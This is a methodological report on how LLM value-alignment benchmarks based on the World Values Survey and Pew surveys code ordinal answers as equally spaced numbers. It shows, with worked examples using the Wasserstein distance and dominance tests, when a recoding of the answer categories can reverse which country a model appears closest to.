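# Treating ordinal survey answers as interval data in language-model value benchmarks

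## How survey answers become a value-alignment score

When a language model is given an opinion survey that asks how important religion is, or whether divorce is ever justifiable, it will usually pick one of the options. Since about 2023, researchers have compared such answers with those of real populations. They summarize the comparison in an alignment score, which measures how close the model's answers are to those of a country or group. Researchers have drawn broad conclusions from these scores, for example that models lean toward the United States, or that a new training method narrows the gap in alignment between rich and poor countries.

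Computing a score requires turning answers into numbers, usually by numbering the options 1, 2, 3, 4. These numbers are evenly spaced, but the survey only establishes the order of the options. Respondents are not asked whether "agree" is as far from "disagree" as it is from "strongly agree".

### The World Values Survey

Many of these benchmarks take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS). Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started it in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study, and it has since reached more than 120 societies. The benchmarks described below use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. In most countries, interviewers questioned adults face to face, but Americans answered online or by telephone. The target effective sample was 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 in small countries and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones. National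 teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) planned to cover over 80 countries.

The two answer formats that matter most here are ratings of importance and degrees of agreement. Question 6 in the Wave 7 master questionnaire of the World Values Survey asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. The options are "very important" (code 1), "rather important" (2), "not very important" (3) and "not at all important" (4). Another question asks how strongly respondents agree that men on the whole make better political leaders than women, with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A single question with ordered categories like these is called a Likert-type item.

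The second format is a ten-point scale. Questions 177 to 195 ask whether each of nineteen acts, including dodging a fare, divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty, can be justified. Only the endpoints have labels, "never justifiable" for 1 and "always justifiable" for 10, so the reader has to guess what an answer of 7 means. IHSN's *Justifiable* (2024), a page in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, shows that US answers on divorce bunch at certain numbers. Of the 2,571 people who gave an answer, 640 chose 5 and 472 chose 10, but only 190 chose 9.

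Interviewers also have codes for "don't know" (−1) and for a refusal (−2), which they must not read aloud. These codes are not part of the ordered scale, so an analyst has to drop them before doing any arithmetic.

### Order without distance

The numbers assigned to survey answers carry different amounts of information depending on the scale. On a nominal scale, the numbers only label categories that have no order, as when the questionnaire asks which party the respondent would vote for. On an ordinal scale, the categories have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. On an interval scale, equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Year of birth is on an interval scale, since the ten years from 1960 to 1970 are as long as those from 1980 to 1990.

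The religion question is ordinal. "Rather important" lies between "very important" and "not very important", but it could be closer to one than to the other. The codes 1, 2, 3, 4 put it exactly halfway, while the codes 1, 5, 6, 7 keep the same order but put it much nearer to "not very important". A recoding replaces the category numbers with others that keep their order (mathematicians call this a monotone transformation). Below, the same recoding applies to both the people and the model unless the text says otherwise.

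Recoding answers can affect a score only by changing the gaps, which are the distances assumed between adjacent categories. The gap between the first and second categories is *g*₁, the next is *g*₂, and so on. We scale the gaps on each question to sum to 1, so that a four-point item and a ten-point item have the same total length. Four evenly spaced categories have three gaps of 1/3 each, while categories coded 1, 5, 6, 7 have gaps of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

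The other two terms, cut point and cumulative share, don't depend on distances between categories. A cut point lies between two adjacent categories and splits the answers into "*k* or lower" and "higher". The cumulative share *F*(*k*) is the share of answers in category *k* or lower. The table shows the cumulative shares for the United States and Germany, calculated from the counts in IHSN's *Important in life* for each country.

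| Importance of religion | Code *k* | US answers | US share | US *F*(*k*) | German answers | German share | German *F*(*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 1 | 859 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 212 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Rather important | 2 | 616 | 0.239 | 0.572 | 376 | 0.247 | 0.386 |
| Not very important | 3 | 589 | 0.228 | 0.800 | 538 | 0.353 | 0.740 |
| Not at all important | 4 | 516 | 0.200 | 1 | 396 | 0.260 | 1 |

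These raw counts of respondents aren't weighted to represent each population, so they can illustrate the arithmetic but don't support exact statements about Americans or Germans. At the middle cut point, 57% of American respondents and 39% of German respondents are on the "important" side.

### From answers to a score

First someone has to get an answer out of the model, and there are four common ways.

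The simplest way to collect a model's answers is to ask once. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS-based questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models and recorded one answer for each question, prompt and country. A single answer cannot show any division of opinion, so it is scored as if it were a population in which everyone chose the same option.

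A model's output is partly random, so asking the same question many times can produce a distribution of answers. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) built distributions this way for 63 personas, which are short descriptions of a person by country, sex, age group and education.

A third method reads the probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling answers. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computed how likely the model was to produce the wording of each option, then rescaled these likelihoods to sum to 1. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which not every company provides.

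Another method is to ask the model for percentages. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) showed models five examples of the format, then had them state what share of answers each option should get. They chose this method because an earlier comparison had found it more accurate than the alternatives. However, stating percentages is a slightly different task from answering the survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that a model may describe a group's opinions well and still fail to reproduce them when it answers one question at a time.

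The wording of the request also affects the model's answers. A researcher can name no country, tell the model that its user is from Egypt, tell it to answer as an Egyptian, or ask it to predict what an Egyptian would say. Wedgwood and colleagues tried all four, and for three of their four models, asking for a prediction moved the answers furthest toward those of the country named.

A benchmark can keep the whole distribution of human answers, as in the table, or reduce it to one number, such as the average or the most common answer. With the answers coded 1 to 4, the average is 2.30 for Americans and 2.73 for Germans. The most common answer is 1 for Americans and 3 for Germans.

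A hypothetical model that always answers "rather important" (code 2) is 0.30 from the United States average and 0.73 from the German average, so it looks much closer to the United States. Measured against each country's most common answer, it is one step from both. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, score models against the most common answer. They square the differences in option numbers, add them up over all questions, take the square root and convert the result into a score out of 100.

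The more popular choice in recent work is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It measures the least total movement along the scale needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. To turn the invented model into the United States, a third of its answers must move down one step to "very important", 23% must move up one step and 20% must move up two. When the categories are ordered along a line, the distance is easier to calculate by multiplying the difference between the two cumulative shares at each cut point by the gap there, then adding up the results.

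$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k \,\bigl|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{country}}(k)\bigr|$$

Here *K* is the number of categories. The model's cumulative shares are 0, 1 and 1 at the three cut points. With every gap between adjacent categories set to 1/3, the model's distance is 0.320 from the United States and 0.338 from Germany. Subtracting each distance from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.680 and 0.662, so the model aligns slightly more with the United States.

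Liu and colleagues write the formula differently, counting each step between neighbouring options as 1 and dividing the total by the number of options minus one. This is the same as setting all gaps equal. Averaging over questions (144 in their case) then gives one alignment score for each model and country, and averaging those scores over countries gives the model's overall score.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 publications that put survey questions to language models, along with the comparison method each used. Eight of those methods do arithmetic on the category numbers, so their scores depend on the numbering: three use squared differences, two the Wasserstein distance, two absolute differences and one a correlation. Another eight ignore the order of the categories. Five of these count exact matches, and three compare the shares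 category by category. Unequal gaps between categories don't affect these eight methods, but if people said "very important", they treat "rather important" as just as wrong as "not at all important".

The table lists no method for the other nine publications. Five of them use the Political Compass or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which come with their own scoring keys, so eight out of 25 may well be an undercount. The list also contains only two uses of the Wasserstein distance, which Czolgowski and Iyasele call the standard metric in the field. Their own study uses it, as do Liu et al., Luo et al. and Wedgwood et al., but none of these four papers is on Libovický's list. Four papers are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that studies still depend on how the answers are numbered.

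### What researchers conclude from the scores

The conclusions come in several types, and they lean on the numbers in different ways.

Some claims are about direction, such as that a model is more permissive or more religious than country A. Wedgwood and colleagues rescale each ordered question to run from 0 to 1, then place answers on ten axes such as religiosity and trust in institutions. To show what the axes are for, they use the example that GPT-5.4 overestimates Latin American optimism about science, which is not one of their results.

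Closeness claims are more common. They state that a model's answers are nearer to one population's than to another's, or that one model is nearer to a population than another model is. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scores 0.897 against the United States and 0.895 against Chile, but 0.786 against Egypt and 0.788 against Myanmar. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model and found that none did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its worst result on China.

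Studies also use these scores to rank models. GPT-5 came first in the study by Liu and colleagues, with an average score of 0.862 across all countries.

The main result of a paper on a new training method is usually the size of an improvement. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 1.07 points out of 100, from 66.22 to 67.29. Luo and colleagues report a gain of 4.62 points, from 81.25 to 85.87, on a mixture of the WVS and a second international survey. They also report that the gap between richer and poorer countries on the WVS shrank from 3.40 points to 1.11. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that extra training cut the Polish model's distance from the survey answers by 16.8%. Claims like these need more than a ranking, because a point has to represent the same difference at 67 as at 81, and on one question as on another.

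The last type concerns spread, or how much opinions differ within or between populations. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues, which found that models pull all cultures toward a moderate global average. "Moderate" and "average" are both positions on a scale, so they depend on where the categories fall on it.

At least some of these claims would change if the gaps were unequal, as the invented model shows. Suppose the step from "very important" to "rather important" is three times as long as each of the other two, so that the gaps are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model's score against the United States then falls from 0.680 to 0.675, while its score against Germany rises from 0.662 to 0.742. The model is now closer to Germany, although its answers are the same. The order already reverses once the first step is about 1.27 times as long as each of the others.

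This example uses one question and a model chosen to fall between two countries. Over a hundred or more questions, the effects of unequal gaps might cancel out or add up. Some comparisons also don't depend on the gaps. For example, at every cut point in the table, a larger share of Americans than of Germans is on the side that gives religion more importance, so Americans rate religion as more important on average whatever gaps are chosen.

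## Coding answer categories as equally spaced numbers

Benchmark papers usually cover the assumption of equal steps in a line or two of the methods section. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, turned Wave 7 of the WVS into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a person's background and a survey question with that person's answer. They kept 239 questions with ordered answers and wrote that the codes "can arguably be considered interval data". They rescaled the codes on each question to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between two answers by subtraction, which makes the gaps between adjacent answers on a question equal. Apart from noting that most of the answers use a Likert format, the paper justifies the assumption only by saying that it makes scoring easier.

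OpinionQA, an earlier benchmark, also treats answer options as equally spaced. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They number the ordered options 1, 2, 3 and so on, without arguing for the equal spacing, and scale the distance in the same way as Liu and colleagues.

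Both teams had good reason to want some measure of distance between answers. Measures that ignore the order of the categories, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, treat an answer one category off as just as wrong as one at the far end of the scale. This justifies codes that increase along the scale, but not equal spacing, since any increasing codes place the first category closer to the second than to the last.

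WorldValuesBench also puts the numbers in the question itself. In the paper's sample prompt, the model has to rate the importance of leisure time on a scale of 1 to 4, with only 1 and 4 defined. Survey respondents instead chose from four worded answers, including "rather important".

The spacing could change which model scores higher. Zhao and colleagues report the share of 36 test questions on which a model's answers come within 0.2 of the human ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 75.0% of the questions and Mixtral-8x7B on 72.2%, or 27 questions against 26. If every person gives the lowest answer on a four-point item and a model splits its answers evenly between the lowest two, the distance with equal steps is 0.17, and the model passes. If the first step made up 0.6 of the scale, the distance would be 0.30 and the model would fail. One such failure for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone would leave the two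 models tied.

### Neutral, missing and refused answers

Some answers, such as "don't know" and "no answer", have no obvious place on the scale. Zhao and colleagues treat these as missing data, so the human distribution describes only people who gave an opinion. The model doesn't have these options because its prompt always calls for a rating.

Santurkar and colleagues also leave refusals out of the distance calculation because they consider it unclear where a refusal would go on the scale. They rescale the model's remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and compare refusal rates separately.

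Leaving refusals out keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can hide a large difference between models and people. People refused about 1.5% of the time, while j1-grande, a model from AI21 Labs, put about 21% of its probability on refusing, and its alignment score leaves that 21% out.

Neutral answers are harder to code because they seem to belong somewhere in the middle. When a question lists "neither" or "about the same" last, Santurkar and colleagues give it the average of the other codes, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5. Anyone who reuses the printed formula with these codes will never get a score below 0.5, because it divides by the number of options minus one, which is 2, although the largest possible distance between codes is 1. Zhao and colleagues instead move such options into their proper order, which also puts the neutral one halfway when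 there are three options.

With five options, the averaging rule can make the distance between two answers depend on the order in which the options are printed. One Pew question runs from "very good for society" to "very bad for society" with "neither" in the middle, so the codes are 1 to 5 and every gap is 1/4 of the scale. If Pew had printed "neither" last, the other four options would get 1 to 4 and "neither" would get their average, 2.5. The gaps would then be 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the distance from "somewhat good" to "neither" would be a third smaller.

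The rule also works only when the options are balanced. One question in the paper has the answers "helping a lot", "helping a little", "hurting a lot" and "neither helping nor hurting". The first three are coded 1, 2 and 3, and "neither" gets their average, 2, which is also the code for "helping a little". The printed list may be missing "hurting a little", which would put "neither" at 2.5.

A middle answer can also mean that the respondent has no view. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) read it that way in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They turned a bias test into agreement scales and counted a middle response as "unknown" when the story gave too little information to answer. They also judged only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA to be clearly ordinal. Others have a weak order or none, so coding them as ordered numbers is a problem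 whatever the spacing.

### Questions with two answers

Questions with only two answers do not have this problem. Pew asked whether engineering animals to grow organs for humans would be an appropriate use of technology or would take technology too far. An analyst could code the answers 1 and 2, or 1 and 50, and scaling would make the gap between them 1 either way. If 60% of people and 45% of a model's responses choose the first option, the distance between the two distributions is 0.15 under every recoding.

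Adding "it depends" as a middle option to a two-answer question creates a second gap, which may not equal the first. Conversely, an analyst can merge four answers into two at a cut point. This removes the unknown gaps, but it loses the difference between "very" and "rather important", and the result may depend on the cut point.

### Stevens's rule

The dispute over arithmetic on codes like these long predates language models. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation is measurable. Its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. The psychologist Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had argued about, suggested in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that its members were really disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". There are several kinds of measurement,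 and each supports different statistics.

Under Stevens's invariance test, a statistic suits a scale if it still holds after every change of numbers that the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the numbers in the same order, so medians and percentiles are permissible. An interval scale allows only changes of unit and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so means and standard deviations are also permissible.

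On the religion question, the median American answer in the counts above is "rather important", and it stays there under any recoding that keeps the answers in order. With the codes 1 to 4, the average is 2.30, which is also nearest to "rather important". Squaring the codes to 1, 4, 9 and 16 keeps their order but changes the average to 6.54, which is slightly nearer to 9 ("not very important") than to 4.

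Stevens still thought that banning averages "would probably serve no good purpose", because most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and averaging them often led to fruitful results. He warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Whether a benchmark can reasonably average its answers is therefore an empirical question about how unequal the intervals are.

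### Lord's football numbers

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a two-page comic story, is the best-known attack on Stevens's rule. In it, a retired professor sells numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so by Stevens's rule nobody should average them. The freshmen buy 1,600 and complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that their numbers average 50.3, against 54.3 for all the numbers in the machine. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that these aren't real quantities, the statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

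The statistician's conclusion is correct, and critics of Stevens have cited the story ever since. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain why the story doesn't refute the rule. The shirt numbers only label the players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that the average works as an interval measure of how far the machine is biased toward low numbers.

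Their reply also applies to benchmarks. Averaging survey codes is valid for testing whether two files of codes came from the same source. But saying that a model is closer to Americans than to Germans on religion is a claim about an attitude, and the codes give only the order of that attitude's levels.

A more practical objection to Stevens is that real data don't fall neatly into his four types. Zand Scholten and Borsboom attribute this objection to Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). OpinionQA's mix of answer sets supports it. This makes Stevens's rule harder to apply, but it doesn't show how far apart the answer categories are.

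### Robust tests and summed scales

Many researchers defend averages by arguing that the usual tests work well anyway. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, argues against reviewers who reject parametric methods, such as the t test for comparing two averages, because a sample is small, the data don't follow a bell curve or the answers come from a Likert scale. Norman cites studies going back to the 1930s that found these methods robust, meaning that they rarely give misleading results even when the data break their assumptions.

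A second defence distinguishes single items from scales made up of several items. Rensis Likert's original method was to give people several related items and add up their answers. A sum of ten five-point items can take 41 values, and uneven steps on one item may offset uneven steps on another. James Carifio and Rocco Perla, two of the main defenders of this view, argue that such sums can be treated as interval data but that single items should not be analysed on their own.

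Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, found that researchers still disagree about treating sums of items as interval data, but largely agree that methods assuming equal steps don't suit single items. This is a problem for the benchmarks, which mostly score single items. Liu and colleagues, for example, score each question separately before averaging. Because their questions cover many topics, averaging the distances also differs from what Likert intended.

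### How averages can reverse a difference

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reject both defences. They looked up every article mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that all of those analysing ordinal data had treated it as metric, as if the distances between answers were known. They then showed that this can make a difference appear where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse it, so that the group with the higher true average appears to have the lower one. They also found that averaging several items doesn't reduce the problem.

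The ordered-probit model, the alternative they recommend, shows how the errors arise. It assumes that each person has an opinion somewhere on a continuous line, that opinions in a group follow a bell curve, and that thresholds divide the line into the answer categories. In an invented example, two groups answer a five-point item with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Opinions in group A average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1. Group B is more divided, with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the resulting average ratings for three versions of group B.

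| True average in A | True average in B | Average rating in A | Average rating in B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.93 | 3.67 | False alarm |
| 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.93 | 3.79 | Inversion |
| 4.0 | 4.43 | 3.93 | 3.93 | Miss |

The ends of the scale cause the problem. Group B has more people with very strong opinions, but they can't give a rating above 5, while its less enthusiastic members can still give ratings low enough to reduce the average. Uneven steps between the thresholds can't be the cause, because the thresholds are evenly spaced.

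Larger samples make this false positive more likely. A t test at the usual 5% level would show a difference about 20% of the time with 50 people in each group, and about 94% of the time with 500 in each. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, raise the same concern about leaderboards on which one language model grades another's answers, namely that collecting more scores can't correct a wrong assumption about the scale.

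*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* argues that researchers have blamed ordinal data for failures caused by answers piling up at the end of a scale. The table fits that description. But the pile-up is partly a coding problem, because a 5 stands for every value above 4.5, however extreme. In the second row, coding the top answer as 6.1 instead of 5 would correctly put group B ahead.

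The examples also depend on a bell curve and a large difference in spread, which makes the errors easy to see. They prove that averages can mislead but provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### Error rates and arbitrary codes

Norman's position and Liddell and Kruschke's can both be right because they address different questions. In the first row of the table, the average *codes* differ, 3.93 against 3.67. A t test that finds a difference between the codes is correct, and with large samples its error rate will be close to the nominal 5%. The result is misleading only if someone reads it as a difference in average opinion. In *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, Williams (2021) similarly separates the level of measurement from a test's statistical assumptions, which rarely refer to it.

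Coding ordinal answers as numbers raises two questions. The first is whether, given the codes, a test's actual false-positive rate matches its stated rate. This depends on sample size and the shape of the data, and robustness to oddly shaped data is a good answer to it. The second is whether the conclusion would change with different codes in the same order, and robustness doesn't help with that. In an example from Karch (2021), the verdict on a new therapy changes between two coding schemes, while a test that uses only the order of the answers gives the same result under both.

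Researchers often treat "parametric" and "metric" as the same thing. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. The most common named test for comparing two conditions was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with 61 uses. It is non-parametric, so it doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does require distances between categories, because it subtracts each person's two ratings and ranks the differences by size. Many researchers still consider it safe for ordinal data.

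The Wasserstein distance likewise works for distributions of any shape but requires someone to supply the length of every gap between adjacent answers. For a benchmark that reports such distances, the most important question is therefore how much they depend on the codes. Sampling error also matters, especially when two models are a fraction of a point apart, but collecting more answers reduces it. Ten times as many answers would make the invented model's scores against the United States and Germany more precise, but would not show whether the first step on the religion scale is long enough to make Germany the closer country.

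## Scores based on average answers

The simplest way to compare a model with a country is to average the answers on each side and subtract. One common score, which Libovický uses, is the squared difference between the model's answer and the population average, averaged over all questions, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Writing the average in terms of cumulative shares shows how such scores depend on the gaps between answer options.

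Give every respondent the top score, *s*_K. Then, at each cut point, take away the gap *g*_k from everyone whose answer lies below it. What remains is the average:

$$\text{mean} = s_K - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k\,F(k)$$

With the religion answers coded 1 to 4, each gap is 1 before scaling, and the US average is 4 − 0.333 − 0.572 − 0.800, or about 2.30 as before. Subtracting the average of one group from that of another removes the top score:

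$$\text{mean}_B - \text{mean}_A = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k\,\bigl[F_A(k) - F_B(k)\bigr]$$

The difference between two averages is therefore a weighted sum of differences in cumulative share, with the gaps as weights.

For the religion question, the US cumulative shares exceed the German ones by 0.194, 0.185 and 0.060 at the three cut points. If the gaps between adjacent answers are equal, the German average is higher by 0.146, or about 15% of the scale. Unequal gaps can change this difference, but only within the range from 0.060 to 0.194.

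### Which group is higher

Because all three differences are positive, no choice of gaps can change which country rates religion as more important. Statisticians call this pattern first-order stochastic dominance, or dominance for short. One distribution dominates another if its cumulative shares are at or below the other's at every cut point and strictly below at one or more.

Dominance is also necessary. If the cumulative shares differ in one direction at some cut points and in the other direction elsewhere, a researcher can make either group average higher by setting one gap between adjacent scores very large and the rest very small. One group therefore averages higher than another under every recoding exactly when its distribution dominates the other's.

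The rule for group averages comes from Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*. Their 2015 working paper states it for well-being as an unobserved continuous quantity, which would make it hard to check. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, point out that this condition is stronger than necessary. Dominance in the answer categories is enough to determine the order of the averages, and anyone with the survey data can check for it. This assumes that the average feeling within each category is the same in both groups, which the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang dispute.

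Kaiser and Vendrik also extended the rule to regressions, which researchers use to compare groups while holding age, income or other characteristics constant. They run one regression per cut point, each predicting whether a person's answer is in category *k* or lower. For any coding of the full scale, the regression coefficient is the sum of these cut-point coefficients, each weighted by the gap between the values assigned to categories *k* and *k* + 1, with the sign reversed. If the cut-point coefficients all have the same sign, no recoding that keeps the answers in order can reverse the result.

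Their main example uses American survey answers from 1973 to 2006, when people could call themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As income per person rose, the shares at both ends fell. With the answers coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness declined slightly. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", average happiness rose instead.

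The differences in this example could be due to sampling error. The original decline is not statistically significant, and no recoding produces a significant rise. A reversal is possible only because the "not too happy" share fell, and that fall isn't significant either. A dominance test can therefore fail because of noise, especially at a cut point where the two groups barely differ.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, replicated economics papers on well-being and found that, for about 60% of the results, some recoding of the answers could reverse the sign. Many of those recodings are extreme, so they also calculated how uneven the gaps between answer scores would have to be, at minimum, to reverse each result. A reversal takes less unevenness when the original effect is small or when the effects at different cut points vary a lot.

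Language models that give only one answer almost always fail the dominance test. For example, the hypothetical model always calls religion "rather important", while a third of Americans chose the higher rating, "very important", and 43% chose one of the two lower ratings. If the gaps between ratings are equal, the average American rating is lower than the model's. It becomes higher once the gap between "very important" and "rather important" is more than about 1.9 times as large as each of the other gaps.

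The same happens whenever some people in a population answer above the model and others below it, which is true of nearly any national sample unless the model picks an end of the scale. This affects the axes on which Wedgwood and colleagues place models and countries, because they compare a single model answer with a human average. A claim that a model is more religious or more optimistic about science than a country depends on the gaps between the model's answer and the country's average on every question where the model doesn't pick an extreme.

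### Which group is nearer

A claim that model M is nearer to population A than to population B is harder to establish because it involves three averages. The test below uses the dominance rule twice. It was derived for this report and is not a published result.

On a line, M is nearer to A than to B exactly when M lies on A's side of the midpoint between them. The midpoint between two averages is the average of a mixed population, half A and half B. So the closeness claim combines two claims about direction:

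- A's average is lower than B's.
- M's average is lower than that of the half-and-half mixture.

Both can also hold with "higher" in place of "lower", but they can't switch together from one to the other as the gaps change. The gaps can change gradually, so A and B could change places only if their averages were equal at some point, and M would then be equally far from both.

Each claim holds under every recoding exactly when there is dominance. In cumulative shares, this means that at every cut point

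$$F_A(k) \ge F_B(k) \quad\text{and}\quad F_M(k) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[F_A(k)+F_B(k)\bigr]$$

or that both inequalities are reversed at every cut point. The two conditions combine into one:

$$F_M(k) - F_B(k) \;\ge\; \bigl|F_M(k) - F_A(k)\bigr| \quad\text{for every } k$$

again with the alternative that the left side has the opposite sign throughout. In words, B must differ from M in the same direction at every cut point, and at each one by at least as much as A does. Leaving aside ties, where M is equally far from both, M is nearer to A under every recoding exactly when this holds.

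Libovický squares the distances, which doesn't change which distance is smaller on a single question. If a comparison passes the test on every question, it also holds after averaging over the questions. If it fails on some questions, the overall result may or may not depend on the gaps between answers.

The model that always answers "rather important" fails the test for the United States and Germany. The first condition holds because the US cumulative shares are higher at every cut point. However, the model's cumulative shares are 0, 1 and 1, while the half-and-half mixture's are 0.236, 0.479 and 0.770, so the model is below the mixture at the first cut point and above it at the other two. The model is closer to the US average when the gaps between answers are equal, but closer to the German average when the first gap is more than about 3.2 times as large as each of the others.

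That is much more than the factor of 1.27 that reversed the order under the Wasserstein distance. With gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the two scores give opposite results for the same answers. The model's average is 0.074 from the US average and 0.091 from the German one, but the Wasserstein distance puts the model nearer to Germany.

A model whose answers are spread more like people's can pass. Suppose 30% of its answers are "very important", 25% "rather important", 24% "not very important" and 21% "not at all important". Because its cumulative shares (0.30, 0.55 and 0.79) are higher than the mixture's at every cut point, its average is nearer to the US average whatever the gaps between the scores assigned to the answers.

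### One answer against another

The test is easiest to see when the model and each person give a single answer. Suppose the model answers 2 on a four-point item, person A answers 1 and person B answers 4. With equal gaps, the model is one step from A and two steps from B. In general, the distance to A is *g*₁ and the distance to B is *g*₂ + *g*₃, so B is nearer when the first gap takes up more than half the scale.

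If A's answer lies between the model's and B's, no recoding can reverse the claim that the model is closer to A than to B. For example, if the model is at 1, A at 2 and B at 4, the distance from the model to B includes the distance from the model to A, so it must be longer. The claim can be reversed only when A and B are on opposite sides of the model.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compare models with people in this way in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, asking each question 20 times and keeping each model's most common answer. They then compared that answer with each of 50,116 respondents' answers, dividing the difference in category numbers by the number of options. By that formula, A in the example would score 0.75 and B 0.50. The paper states that the formula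 implicitly assumes equal distances between answers.

Equal spacing also creates ties. Someone who answers 1 and someone who answers 3 get the same score against a model that answers 2. If the gap between 1 and 2 differs from the gap between 2 and 3, the tie breaks, so the spacing alone determines which person the model resembles more.

Wightman and colleagues average these scores over the people in a group, such as everyone with a given level of education, which is different from measuring the distance to the group's average answer. If half a group answers 1 and half answers 3, the average with equal gaps is 2. A model that answers 2 is at distance zero from that average but one step away from every member of the group. The closeness test for averages therefore doesn't settle the paper's group comparisons, which depend on the whole distribution of answers.

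A closeness claim can also compare two answers from the same model. Wedgwood and colleagues measure whether naming a country moves a model's answer on their axes toward that country's average. In this case, the population replaces M in the test, and the model's new and old answers replace A and B. The improvement holds under every recoding only if nobody in the population is past the old answer, on the side away from the new one, and at least half the people chose the new answer or one further from the old answer.

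Suppose a model first says that religion is "very important" and, on learning that its user is American, changes to "rather important". In the counts above, 67% of Americans chose "rather important" or a lower rating, so the model has moved nearer to the US average under any recoding. If it changes to "not very important" instead, only 43% chose that rating or a lower one. With equal gaps between answers, this change still reduces the distance to the average, from 1.30 steps to 0.70. It would increase the distance only if the gap between "rather important" and "not very important" were more than about five times as long as each of the other gaps. The claim that this larger change brings the model nearer to the average therefore fails the strict test, but it is still reasonable to believe, because only very uneven gaps would make it false.

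### A study of morality across cultures

Many published comparisons of averages can't be checked this way because the papers don't report the necessary shares. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) averages each of 55 countries' answers to the nineteen WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce or tax cheating can be justified. It rescales the averages so that −1 means "never justifiable" and 1 means "always justifiable". The overall survey average was −0.576. The models, all small and now old, had averages ranging from 0.104 for OPT-125M to 0.474 for BLOOM. The paper concludes that models make these acts look more acceptable than people consider them.

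The researchers scored each country and act using the probabilities a model assigned to sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and "In the United States abortion is never justifiable", rather than asking it to answer on the ten-point scale. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over five pairs of judgments and two phrasings.

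A score of 0 means that the model assigns the opposing sentences equal probability on average. There is no basis for equating this score with the middle of the survey scale, and a model scored this way has no cumulative shares to compare with a country's. Even if the survey answers were equally spaced, the human and model scores would still be in different units.

On a scale from −1 to 1, a country's average stays at or below zero under every recoding exactly when at least half its respondents answer "never justifiable". If fewer than half do, a large enough gap between the first two answers makes the average positive. This applies to American answers on divorce, because 1,302 of the 2,571 people in IHSN's counts chose 5, 9 or 10, which leaves fewer than half who could have answered "never justifiable". But 82% chose something below 10, so a large enough gap between the last two answers makes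 the average negative. Whether the average American answer leans toward or against divorce therefore depends on the coding.

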